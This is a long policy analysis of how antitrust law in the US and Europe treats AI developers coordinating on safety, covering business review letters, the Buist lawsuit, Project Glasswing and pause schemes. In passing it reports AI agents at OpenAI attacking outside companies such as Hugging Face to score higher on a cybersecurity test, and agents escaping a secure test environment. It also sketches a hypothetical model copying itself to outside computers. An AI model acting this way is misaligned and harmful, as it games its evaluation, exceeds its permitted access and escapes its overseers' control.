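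4. Obtain the notice that dissolved the cooperation and test whether it is true. Shared databases, group chats and regular calls often outlast the project they served, so the reviewer should check who still has access and when they last used it.
5. Study bids and price changes for at least two years afterwards. Identical bids are suspicious, as they were in steel, and so are customers who suddenly stop switching between suppliers.
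6. Interview customers and the competitors who were not in the group, because they may have noticed higher prices or refusals to supply that do not appear in the participants' records.
7. Count the requests that officials refused or narrowed and those that applicants dropped, including informal enquiries. Without them, the approval rate says little about how strict the officials were.
8. Establish what the participants would have done without the clearance. Emails and legal advice from the weeks before the request can show whether they were waiting for permission or had already started.

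## What AI companies asked for in 2026 and how officials answered

AI companies that wanted to cooperate on safety in 2026 had less official guidance than medical distributors had in 2020. In December 2024, the DOJ and FTC withdrew their 2000 *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which their joint statement on COVID-19 had cited for joint research and sharing know-how. They had already withdrawn the 1996 statement on health care in 2023. The joint statement had called five kinds of cooperation generally lawful, but by 2026 only lobbying was supported entirely by an authority still in effect.

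The withdrawal removed two tests that a company lawyer could apply without consulting anyone, though it did not make any collaboration unlawful. Under the 2000 guidelines, the agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration whose members together held no more than 20 percent of each affected market. They also would not normally challenge joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could do closely competing work. Neither test protected agreements that were illegal per se.

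If Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (SpaceX's AI business) had set up joint research on monitoring AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, they would have needed three comparable developers outside the project. They might have pointed to Meta and the larger Chinese companies. Since December 2024, their lawyers have had to argue from court decisions instead.

The FTC voted three to two to withdraw the guidelines, with Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman the following month, voting against. On 23 February 2026, the FTC, now led by Ferguson, and the DOJ opened their inquiry into new guidelines. It is unclear whether they have published a draft.

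The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, discussed AI in its comment to the inquiry and argued that cooperation between firms can help competition where technology changes fast and fixed costs are high. It said the agencies should ask whether a collaboration is likely to hurt consumers by restricting output, coordinating prices, excluding rivals or suppressing innovation. A shared record of attacks on AI systems would easily pass that test, but an agreement to improve models more slowly would be much less likely to pass, because an opponent could call it both a restriction of output and a suppression of innovation.

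### From a research essay to a public request

Before 2026, Anthropic had recommended that regulators explain what safety coordination existing antitrust law allows. In 2026 its in-house institute discussed a more ambitious kind of coordination in an essay on recursive self-improvement, the prospect of an AI system that designs and builds its own successor without human help. The essay concluded that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the most advanced AI development. Felstead (2026) pointed out in *Lawfare* on 29 June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause.

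The idea became more urgent after a security breach in which AI agents at OpenAI attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. He said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI development so that society had time to prepare for new capabilities. Some OpenAI researchers went further and signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". One of them, Leo Gao, compared what was coming to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and called for a coordinated slowdown.

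A company that pauses its own training needs no antitrust permission, because it has made no agreement with a rival. But it may lose customers to competitors that keep training, which is why the petitioners wanted coordination.

### Amodei's three steps

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the petition's title in the second week of September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that the agents in the OpenAI incident had attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

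He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Leading developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

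Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and called on governments to require it of other leading developers. The second step raised the antitrust problem. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei thought government mediation would help and that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver.

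The second step combines activities with very different legal risks. Developers that agree on a test for whether a model can break into a computer network can still release products whenever they like. An agreement not to train a more capable model before spring is riskier because it leaves customers with no faster competitor to turn to. Amodei wrote that pacing would not halt training or technical progress, and would only ensure that companies took enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it. He also hoped it would let developers do this without sacrificing commercial advantage, which gives them a reason to join but is also a reason an antitrust lawyer would expect to hear from members of a cartel.

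According to Stan, Altman said two days after the essay that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. If the companies were comparing methods for detecting dangerous behaviour in models, they probably needed no waiver. A joint release schedule would be more likely to need one.

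### A narrow exemption in the defence bill

Senators began seeking an antitrust exemption for AI companies before Amodei published his essay. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that earlier in the year they had secured a narrow one in the annual defence policy bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation. By 17 September, Gold was reporting that the attempt had run into further negotiations, though the debate over AI safety had given it new significance. Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Adam Schiff, who are pictured in the article, presumably took part.

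Whether an exemption is narrow depends on its wording. Congress had written one for a related purpose in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act lets private companies exchange technical signs of a cyberattack and help each other prevent or contain one without violating the antitrust laws. It also states that nothing in it permits price fixing, market allocation, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning".

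Under wording like this, OpenAI could tell Anthropic exactly how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic could check whether its own agents were trying the same thing. Such an exemption would settle the legality of the least controversial safety work, but it would not cover sharing the planned release date of a new model or agreeing on the pace of AI development.

An American exemption would also have no effect outside the United States. The companies sell in Europe, where Article 101 could still apply to an agreement between them, just as Norway's exemption for its airlines could not suspend European law.

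### Ferguson's suspicion

The first public sign of the Trump administration's view came on 15 September, when FTC chair Ferguson spoke at Georgetown University, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). Ferguson said that when companies ask Washington for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off". He did not name Anthropic, and he said that he was giving his personal opinion and that the president would set federal policy on AI.

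His argument was about combining regulation with an antitrust exemption. Regulation can raise the cost of entering a market, which protects existing companies, and an exemption would let those companies coordinate with each other. Together, the two could leave a few developers with no new competitors and no need to compete among themselves. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* describes his remarks as doubt about the companies' sincerity.

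Amodei's plan does have both parts, since he wanted governments to require outside evaluators and to support coordination between developers. Large companies can absorb the cost of evaluators more easily than small ones, but it would probably deter few of the companies his proposal was aimed at, which develop the most advanced models and already spend enormous sums. Ferguson's argument is stronger against limits on progress, which could protect today's leaders by slowing anyone who was catching up.

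His doubts could matter even though he cannot grant or refuse an exemption. Staff at his agency, the FTC, write advisory opinions, and the attorney general must consult the FTC chair twice before a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act can take effect.

The administration later appeared to take a similar line. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" is a business term for building an advantage that keeps competitors out.

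A broad exemption for a slowdown goes well beyond the narrow waiver for certain conversations that Amodei had described. The companies may have asked for more in private than he did in public, or officials may have described the request by its likely effect. The narrow waiver is closer to what authorities did in 2020, when they mostly cleared specific tasks and never offered an entire industry general permission to slow down.

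A company can't predict from either response how the Justice Department would answer a request about a particular plan. The Antitrust Division decides such requests on the facts submitted, and officials who would reject a slowdown outright could still accept a plan to share test results.

### Buist v. Anthropic

Three days after Ferguson spoke, four consumers brought a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They allege that the companies violated Section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly. They want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

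Stan describes a complaint that relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and OpenAI's response as the acceptance. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They may not need to, because under *Professional Engineers* a sincere belief that competition is dangerous is not a defence.

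The plaintiffs also argue from the waiver request that if Amodei thought some conversations needed a waiver, the companies knew they were coordinating and showed intent by going ahead without one. They add that no waiver exists, Congress has enacted no exemption and no agency compelled the conduct. The last point would counter the defence that protected the medical distributors in 2020, when FEMA directed and supervised their deliveries.

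This use of the request could discourage other companies from seeking clearance publicly. But the plaintiffs' inference depends on OpenAI having gone ahead anyway, so it would be much weaker against a company that asked and then waited.

The case still has obvious weaknesses. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs must allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, since companies may lawfully behave alike if each decides for itself. Altman could have agreed with Amodei about the danger without promising him anything. Lehane confirmed joint work, but not joint limits on development. He also mentioned only Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the plaintiffs need other facts to bring in SpaceXAI.

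People who pay a developer directly can claim damages under federal law, but they must also show that they lost money. To do that, they would have to prove that they would otherwise have had better models sooner. If they succeeded, and the slowdown had made a monthly subscription worth one dollar less per month to 10 million people for a year, their loss would be $120 million and the companies could owe triple that, $360 million.

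Federal rules give a defendant 21 days to respond after receiving a complaint, or 60 days if it waives formal delivery, and courts often allow more. It is unclear how the four companies have responded or whether the judge has ruled on any substantive issue. They would naturally first move to dismiss, arguing that the public statements do not amount to an agreement.

A letter from the Justice Department might have helped the companies by recording exactly what they planned to do together and what they had promised not to do, but it would not have prevented this suit.

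### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord also advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed.

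These commitments need no antitrust clearance because each company can carry them out alone. Google, for example, can hire an auditor without telling OpenAI anything. The commitments could also replace some cooperation between rivals, because an evaluator who has worked inside several companies can see which safety practices are missing without passing one company's plans to another.

It is unclear whether the accord mentions antitrust law. The accord could not create an exemption in any case, because only Congress can do that. At most, the administration could promise that its own enforcers would hold back, but that promise would not bind the states or the plaintiffs in *Buist*. A company might claim immunity by arguing that its promises to the president put it under federal direction, but voluntary commitments would be a weak basis for that claim.

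### What critics and antitrust lawyers preferred

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, opposed an exemption and called the request for one a ruse, but they proposed a way to structure safety talks until Washington offered better leadership. Miller, a lawyer who advises companies, similarly argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, because several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

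In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether AI companies that coordinate a slower rollout for safety need special protection. The experts could choose between relying on existing law and creating an exemption or guidance. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) prints their answers without names and omits the number of respondents, so it shows the range of expert opinion better than how common each view was.

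Most respondents rejected an exemption but welcomed guidance. One thought the ordinary rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, and asked for "prompt (!)" answers to requests for business review letters and advisory opinions. That respondent also warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that harm competition. Another thought a business review letter was well suited to the problem but had limited confidence in today's agencies.

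Others wanted no special treatment. One preferred regulation that sets rules in advance, arguing that developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives. Another accepted that the lack of an exemption might deter useful cooperation, but thought a standard-setting organisation could handle safety under existing law.

The sharpest disagreement was over whether safety may count in antitrust analysis. One respondent objected that the first option would encourage agencies and courts to weigh harm to competition against other kinds of benefit, which *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids. The respondent also warned that agencies and courts that accepted safety as a justification might soon have to accept other social goals. The respondent preferred agency guidance to legislation because agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily when the technology changes.

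That preference is hard to reconcile with the objection. If the Supreme Court's decision rules out a safety justification, guidance cannot restore it, because the agencies cannot change the law that courts apply. Guidance would then help only with cooperation that also benefits competition, such as shared testing that lets developers release reliable products sooner. Congress would have to act to allow an agreement simply to go slower. At least one respondent was willing to consider that, and thought any explicit coordination needed either an exemption or guidance.

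### Has anyone asked for a letter?

In the reports of the September debate, no AI company had publicly confirmed requesting a business review letter on safety coordination. In November, the Chamber's respondents were still recommending such letters as potentially helpful. A request could be pending without outsiders knowing, because the Justice Department normally publishes the request together with its answer. The companies' approaches to regulators about a broad exemption were a different kind of request, because a business review letter cannot exempt anyone from antitrust law.

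OpenAI may also have made a letter harder to obtain, because Lehane had said that the joint work was already several weeks old. The Antitrust Division normally doesn't review work that is already under way. An AI company would have to persuade the Division to make an exception, as it did for the medical distributors, or ask only about a new project.

### From a waiver to legislation

By the end of November Amodei had turned to legislation. He proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced development. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he listed other voluntary steps it had taken towards the same principles. He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable.

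He also described his second step differently. In September, it was for developers in democratic countries to coordinate on standards and limits, but in November he summarised it as democratic governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI.

If Congress limited the pace of AI development, the companies would need no antitrust waiver to comply, because each would be obeying the law separately, not agreeing with a competitor. *Noerr* already protects their right to lobby together for such a law. Until Congress passed one, though, any understanding between them about pace would remain exposed to suits like *Buist*.

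## Testing AI safety agreements against the 2020 conditions

The Justice Department did not issue a checklist with its COVID-19 letters, but its reasoning about the medical distributors overlaps with the conditions that European and British officials set. Together they suggest six questions about any proposed agreement between AI developers:

1. **Has a public authority declared an emergency?** Before the distributors applied, the health secretary had declared a public health emergency and the president a national one. The Department of Justice called the circumstances "exceptionally pressing and unlikely to recur frequently".
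2. **Did the government ask for the cooperation, and will it supervise?** FEMA did both, and it had statutory power to coordinate relief work by private companies.
3. **Will the public get more of something it needs, or get it sooner?** The distributors promised not to use their cooperation to reduce output.
4. **Will sensitive information stay away from competitors?** Each distributor was to send its figures only to the agency that asked for them.
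5. **Does the cooperation have a fixed end?** The distributors could cooperate only while FEMA needed help with shortages.
6. **Is there no less restrictive way to get the same result?** The distributors told the Department that they could not deliver supplies as quickly without cooperating. The European Commission and the CMA made necessity an express condition.

An emergency justifies a quick review and increases the benefits of cooperation. If an agency also compels and supervises the work, the companies may be immune from antitrust liability even if output falls. Otherwise they need a benefit that antitrust law recognises, which in 2020 was almost always more or faster supply. Data controls, an end date and a lack of alternatives reduce the risk of harm, but they cannot replace that benefit.

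A plan can be cleared without good answers to all six questions. No agency directed the antibody makers, but the Department still cleared their exchange because it would increase output.

As of December 2026, no American authority appears to have declared an emergency over AI safety. President Trump's June finding under the Defense Production Act concerned weapons production. In April 2020, the Justice Department could cite more than 200,000 infections and 4,500 deaths. AI developers can cite the attack on Hugging Face, but would otherwise have to rely mostly on forecasts.

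### Sharing vulnerability and incident reports

If someone tricks one company's model into helping with a cyberattack, the same trick may work on a competitor's model. A warning from the first company lets the competitor block it. Sharing these warnings doesn't reduce anyone's output and gives customers more secure products, so it does well on the supply condition even without an emergency.

A useful report describes the attack, the safeguard that failed and the repair, but it can leave out the customers affected and the company's commercial plans. Reports about unreleased models are harder to redact because they reveal that a model exists and roughly what it can do. Companies could send those reports to a neutral body that passes on only the method of attack. The legal scholar Madhavi Singh mentions plans for a centre of this kind, supervised by the Department of Homeland Security.

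Attacks will not stop on a particular date, so the companies could ask for one year's clearance and then reapply, as the 2020 letters allowed. Publishing every report would be less restrictive than a private exchange, but it would reveal weaknesses to attackers before anyone had fixed them.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, already runs a voluntary exchange. Its members have been cautious about discussing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a competitor's model. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, as testifying that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it.

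That caution makes more sense for countermeasures than for identification. Two companies that compare suspicious network addresses are exchanging technical facts, but if they also agree to close the same customers' accounts, they may be organising a boycott. They can avoid this if each company decides for itself whom to block, as the money transmitters did with their database of dismissed agents.

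Lawyers disagree about whether the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already covers such exchanges. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the Act covers relevant safety research, while Just Security argues that it does not cover the new AI risks. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the DOJ and FTC for guidance on AI safety and security collaboration. Guidance or a business review letter would probably be enough for a plan limited to technical reports.

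### Joint testing of unreleased models

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, but only on models that were already public. Felstead suggests they may have feared closer scrutiny if they had included unreleased ones. Testing models before release is more useful because the developer can still fix them before customers depend on them.

They also reveal more. An engineer who spends a week with a competitor's unreleased model learns how good it is and can guess when it will go on sale. Her employer might then launch its own model earlier, or decide it can safely wait.

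An independent tester can prevent most of this. Suppose four developers submit models to a laboratory that measures how well the models can break into computer networks. The laboratory gives each developer its own score and tells all four whether any model crossed the danger threshold, without naming the model. The plasma companies used a similar arrangement in 2021, when each sent its first comments on quality standards only to a government agency.

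Joint testing should also do well on the supply condition if each company remains free to release its model whenever it likes. The Mercatus Center lists safety testing among the AI collaborations that are often good for competition. If the four developers agreed that nobody would release a model until all four had passed the tests, they would be coordinating their launches, and a court might treat the testing plan as a pause.

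Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside inspectors, known as embedded evaluators, which are a less restrictive alternative to joint testing. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic offered them desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. Applicants would therefore have to explain what joint testing adds. They could argue that a competitor's engineers know of dangerous behaviour that the developer's own tests miss, and that results from different companies are hard to compare unless everyone runs the same tests.

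Joint testing also fits the National Cooperative Research and Production Act quite well. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks the Act would probably cover joint work to design and test methods for attacking models. But the Act guarantees rule-of-reason review only to people who make or carry out a contract. Needing a contract is a minor obstacle for tests that companies plan months ahead, but a larger one for engineers who need to call a competitor the same afternoon.

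### Project Glasswing

In 2026 Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model that found thousands of security flaws in one day, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave more than 40 companies access to the model instead of releasing it publicly. The group, called Project Glasswing, included Apple, Google, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase. Members could use the model only to find and repair weaknesses in important systems, and would share what they learned.

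Singh warns that the project could violate Section 1 in two ways. Large competitors were exchanging technical information in private, which can be unlawful even if they never discuss prices. They also had a tool that firms outside the group lacked. Google could secure its browser before smaller browser makers could secure theirs, and CrowdStrike gained an advantage over smaller security firms. OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were not members, and Singh finds it unclear how companies qualified.

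Her argument about exclusion depends on who chose the members. A supplier that chooses its own customers has usually not agreed with competitors to exclude anyone, so a plaintiff would struggle to show a boycott if Anthropic alone picked the members. The risk would be much greater if Google and Microsoft helped to pick them.

Singh proposes that the companies ask for a business review letter, and cites the COVID-19 letters to show that the Justice Department can answer quickly. The Department could limit the information members exchange, the period of exclusive access and the uses of the model. It could also examine whether security justified withholding the model from others, and prevent the group's practices from becoming standards that keep new companies out.

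The COVID-19 letters are a good precedent for the procedure. But Singh describes Glasswing as operating without government oversight, so the antibody makers are a closer comparison than the distributors. Like the antibody makers' exchange, which was meant to increase the supply of medicines, Glasswing increases the supply of secure software, even though it restricts access to the model.

Anthropic's arrangement does worse on alternatives. The European Commission cleared the drug makers' cooperation in 2020 on condition that any manufacturer could join, and the CMA warned large retailers not to exclude smaller rivals. Anthropic could not admit everyone without giving attackers the same tool, but it could publish its criteria and admit any company that meets them. Members that find a flaw in shared software could send the fix to outsiders and other members at the same time. Exclusive access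 could end after 90 days unless Anthropic shows that a wider release would still be dangerous.

With those changes, Glasswing would be a plausible candidate for a letter. OpenAI's first release of GPT-5.6 is an easier case because, according to Just Security, the company limited access to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request.

### A coordinated pause

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a pause that dangerous test results would trigger. Felstead sets out the scheme in five steps:

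1. Testers check the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, and withholds related research.
3. The other developers receive notice of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developers study the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

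Alaga and Schuett described four versions, and Felstead assessed how an American court might treat each one.

| Version | What the developers commit to | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing; each decides alone, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Mutual auditor | Each signs its own contract with the same auditor, and stops if its own or a competitor's model fails | Serious, but an independent auditor and objective tests might secure the rule of reason |
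| Pausing agreement | A joint contract to commission tests, report failures and stop | Highest; a court could condemn it per se |
| Legal requirement | Whatever the law prescribes | None for complying |

The antitrust risk rises as private companies commit themselves more firmly, but disappears when the law requires the commitment. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that effective pauses need commitments, notices, verification and penalties for cheating. A plaintiff could use each of these to prove that an agreement existed.

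Separate contracts with an auditor do not fully remove the antitrust problem. If OpenAI's contract requires it to stop work when Google's model fails a test, the two companies' contracts work much like one agreement between them.

A voluntary pause is lawful but puts the company that stops at a competitive disadvantage. The evaluation group METR found that the length of software task an AI system can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months, according to Felstead. A developer that stopped for four months while its competitors continued could fall one doubling behind. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause, but no developer stopped.

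AI companies sometimes pause training even when their competitors don't. A week after publishing *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had escaped a secure test environment. But a company that has just lost control of its own system has reasons to pause that its competitors do not share.

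A pausing agreement does badly on most of the six questions, above all because it would reduce what AI companies supply to the public. In 2020, officials asked the distributors to cooperate. In 2026, employees asked Washington to help build a slowdown plan, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Notices of failed tests would reveal how far a competitor had got. The pause would end when models met a threshold, which could take weeks or years.

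### The objection from *Professional Engineers*

The distributors' letter supports the case against a pause by AI developers. The distributors cooperated to get more masks to hospitals sooner, and the Department relied on their promise not to reduce output. It described harmful collaborations as those that make it easier to raise prices or to reduce "output, quality, service, or innovation". An agreement to pause would deliberately delay output and innovation, because customers would get new models later.

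A court could condemn such an agreement per se. Even under the rule of reason, the developers would have to overcome *Professional Engineers*. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* (O'Keefe 2021) notes that the engineers' argument that low bids would lead to unsafe work closely resembles the case for slowing an AI race, in which competition leads companies to spend too little on safety.

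The U.S. Supreme Court called the engineers' defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It held that Congress had already chosen competition, and that judges may not reopen that choice industry by industry. The Court did not deny that bad engineering can kill people, but it gave no weight to the fact that engineers often work on large projects affecting public safety, because an exception for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

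The Court took the same approach in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), ruling against dentists who had agreed not to send X-rays to insurers. The dentists had argued that insurers would misuse the X-rays and patients would get worse care.

Some governments let competitors jointly cut output in 2020, notably dairy farmers and potato growers. But they did so by legislation, and for goods for which demand had collapsed, which has not happened with AI models.

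### Safety as product quality

Developers could reply that an unsafe model is a bad product, so an agreement not to release one improves quality. O'Keefe finds some support for this in later cases. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court recognised that private safety standards can help competition if they rest on objective expert judgment and the procedure keeps companies with a commercial interest from biasing the result. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Court required a full analysis of restrictions on dentists' advertising, partly because patients struggle to judge the quality of dental work.

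Buyers of AI models have a similar problem. A subscriber can tell whether a model writes good code, but not whether it would deceive its developer during a test. O'Keefe therefore proposes that a professional body of AI engineers adopt an ethical rule against building unsafe systems. He compares it to the medical profession's rule against unscientific treatments. In *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1983), a federal appeals court declined to hold that rule illegal per se.

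He claims only that this approach offers a respectable argument for applying the rule of reason, under which the developers could still lose. The approach also requires a rule that comes from a professional body and does not directly limit price or output. Anthropic and OpenAI are competing businesses with a great deal of money at stake, so they fit the model less well than an engineers' association would.

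The argument works best for a narrow standard, such as a rule that members may not release a model that helps an untrained person make a biological weapon. Each company can still train and sell anything that meets the standard. The argument works poorly for an agreement to stop all advanced training for six months, because that would also delay models that might have been safe.

### Harm to people outside the market

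A collapsed bridge mostly harms people near it, but an AI system that escapes control might harm people everywhere, including many who never bought it. Felstead suggests that a court might see this as a difference in kind and be more lenient towards a pause triggered by test results and monitored by outsiders.

This is probably the best reason for wanting a pause, but a weak defence in court. O'Keefe explains that only benefits to consumers in the market count under *California Dental*, so developers could not rely on the risk their systems pose to the general public. The engineers' argument was also about the general public, since most people who cross a bridge did not hire the engineer.

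Suppose a three-month pause would cost subscribers $100 million and remove a 1 percent chance of an attack that causes $300 billion in damage. The expected saving is $3 billion, thirty times the cost. An antitrust court would probably not count most of that saving because it goes to people who aren't the developers' customers.

The rule also has practical justifications. One expert the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted thought the agencies lacked the expertise to weigh competition against other public benefits. A judge would have to decide whether the chance of disaster was 1 percent or one in a million, relying largely on evidence from companies that want permission to compete less.

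### Government direction

The developers could also have the government make the decision. The Department of Justice accepted that the distributors might decide output and allocation at FEMA's direction. By the same reasoning, if a federal agency with the necessary authority directed AI developers to stop training certain models and supervised the stop, the developers could claim immunity.

This reply avoids *Professional Engineers* because the companies no longer argue that they may decide for themselves when competition is too dangerous. But an official who only encourages a pause, or sits in while companies negotiate one, does not compel it. Amodei suggested this weaker role for the government. According to an Associated Press report on the *Buist* lawsuit, he wrote that it would help if the government mediated "or at least enable[d]" talks between developers, and that the government would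 not need to take part.

The plaintiffs in *Buist* make a similar distinction. They object to an agreement between competitors but accept that a company may slow down alone. Fortune reports that they also do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

### The European conditions

An American order or exemption would not determine whether an agreement is lawful in Europe. *AI & Antitrust: Reconciling Tensions Between Competition Law and Cooperative AI Development* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examines fourteen kinds of cooperation between AI companies under EU law and concludes that none should raise serious concerns if the companies structure it carefully. The companies can either design an agreement so that it does not restrict competition under Article 101(1), or show that it meets the four conditions in Article 101(3).

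Incident reports suit the first approach. Hua and Belfield argue that sharing incidents and setting safety benchmarks can benefit every company, and that AI companies compete on responsible development. Developers would have to keep prices and launch plans out of the exchange and leave each company free to exceed the common benchmark.

Joint testing could follow the same approach if an independent laboratory held the results. A closed group like Glasswing would be more likely to need an exemption under Article 101(3). Its members could point to technical progress and safer products for consumers, but they would also have to show that each exclusion was indispensable and leave outsiders able to compete.

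A pause would certainly need Article 101(3), and each condition would cause difficulty:

- **Progress.** The developers would need evidence that the pause leads to safer or better systems, for example because researchers use the time to repair a known fault.
- **A fair share for consumers.** European subscribers would wait longer for new models. They would also be among the people whom the pause protects, but the developers would have to show that this protection makes up for the delay.
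- **Indispensability.** The pause could cover only models with the dangerous capability and last only until the repair. The developers would have to explain why pausing separately would not work.
- **Remaining competition.** A pause works best if every leading developer joins, but then customers may have nowhere else to go. The developers could keep competing on price, service and existing models.

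These conditions still leave more room for a pause than the American per se rule does. The Commission's pandemic measures add little room, because outside farming they covered plans to increase output.

Constantin argues that Europe has no waiver to grant, and that its only soft safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability. Developers could still ask for informal guidance under the 2022 notice, but a guidance letter would not stop private claims. Hua and Belfield mention a British case in which consumers sought £14 billion from Mastercard, even though the Commission had not fined the company in its original decision.

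### A stop that a public body orders

The simplest redesign is to replace the agreement with a public order. According to Felstead, a statute requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds would be the cleanest solution but is the least likely in the near term.

Suppose one developer's model copies itself to outside computers during a test, and the developer reports this to a public safety agency. The agency orders every company that is training a similar model to pause training for 30 days. It tells them which capability to look for but not who reported the incident. Inspectors check that the companies have paused. After 30 days the order lapses unless the agency publishes reasons for renewing it.

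| Question | Agreement among developers | Public order |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | The companies judge the danger | The agency makes a finding that a court can review |
| Request and supervision | None, or encouragement | The agency orders the stop and inspects |
| Supply | Falls by private agreement | Also falls, but by public decision |
| Sensitive information | Competitors notify each other | Companies report only to the agency |
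| End | The companies agree when to resume | The order expires unless the agency renews it |
| Alternatives | The companies say there are none | The agency must consider narrower orders |

A public order would still be imperfect. There are only four or five leading developers, so the others could often guess whose model had failed. The order would not apply to developers abroad, and an agency could misjudge a danger or use its power for political ends. Anthropic has acknowledged that no institution yet has both the authority and the technical ability to decide when a model is too dangerous to build or release.

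The American government already has some power over individual models. According to Just Security, it imposed export controls for 18 days on Claude Mythos and Fable, a more restricted Anthropic model. Export controls limit who can use a model abroad but do not stop a company from training the next one. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) describes a broader proposal Amodei made in June, which included mandatory testing for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

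Congress could also let companies coordinate under strict conditions. Schiff, Banks and two House members introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July 2026. It would go further than the 2015 cybersecurity law by protecting coordinated delays in developing or releasing AI as well as exchanges of information. The delays would have to address one of six listed risks, such as help with making weapons or a substantial loss of human control.

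Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before a delay began. A company that was sued would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only to address a listed risk. The Department could still ask a court to stop conduct that broke antitrust law, and a court could also stop conduct likely to make the risk worse.

Just Security calls abuse under these conditions highly unlikely. Its contributors had drafted an earlier proposal and advised the bill's sponsors, so they are not neutral. The exclusive-purpose requirement is strict, though. A company might lose the defence if an executive wrote in an email that a pause would also help it catch up with a competitor.

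A developer could also ask an agency to sponsor a voluntary agreement under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, but that would need a presidential finding that covered the danger.

### What a credible request would contain

Developers that want a business review letter for safety work should apply before they start, and keep any plan to delay models out of the request. A request that gives officials what they need to answer the six questions would include:

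- **The danger.** Test results or incident records, with an assessment by somebody who does not work for the applicants.
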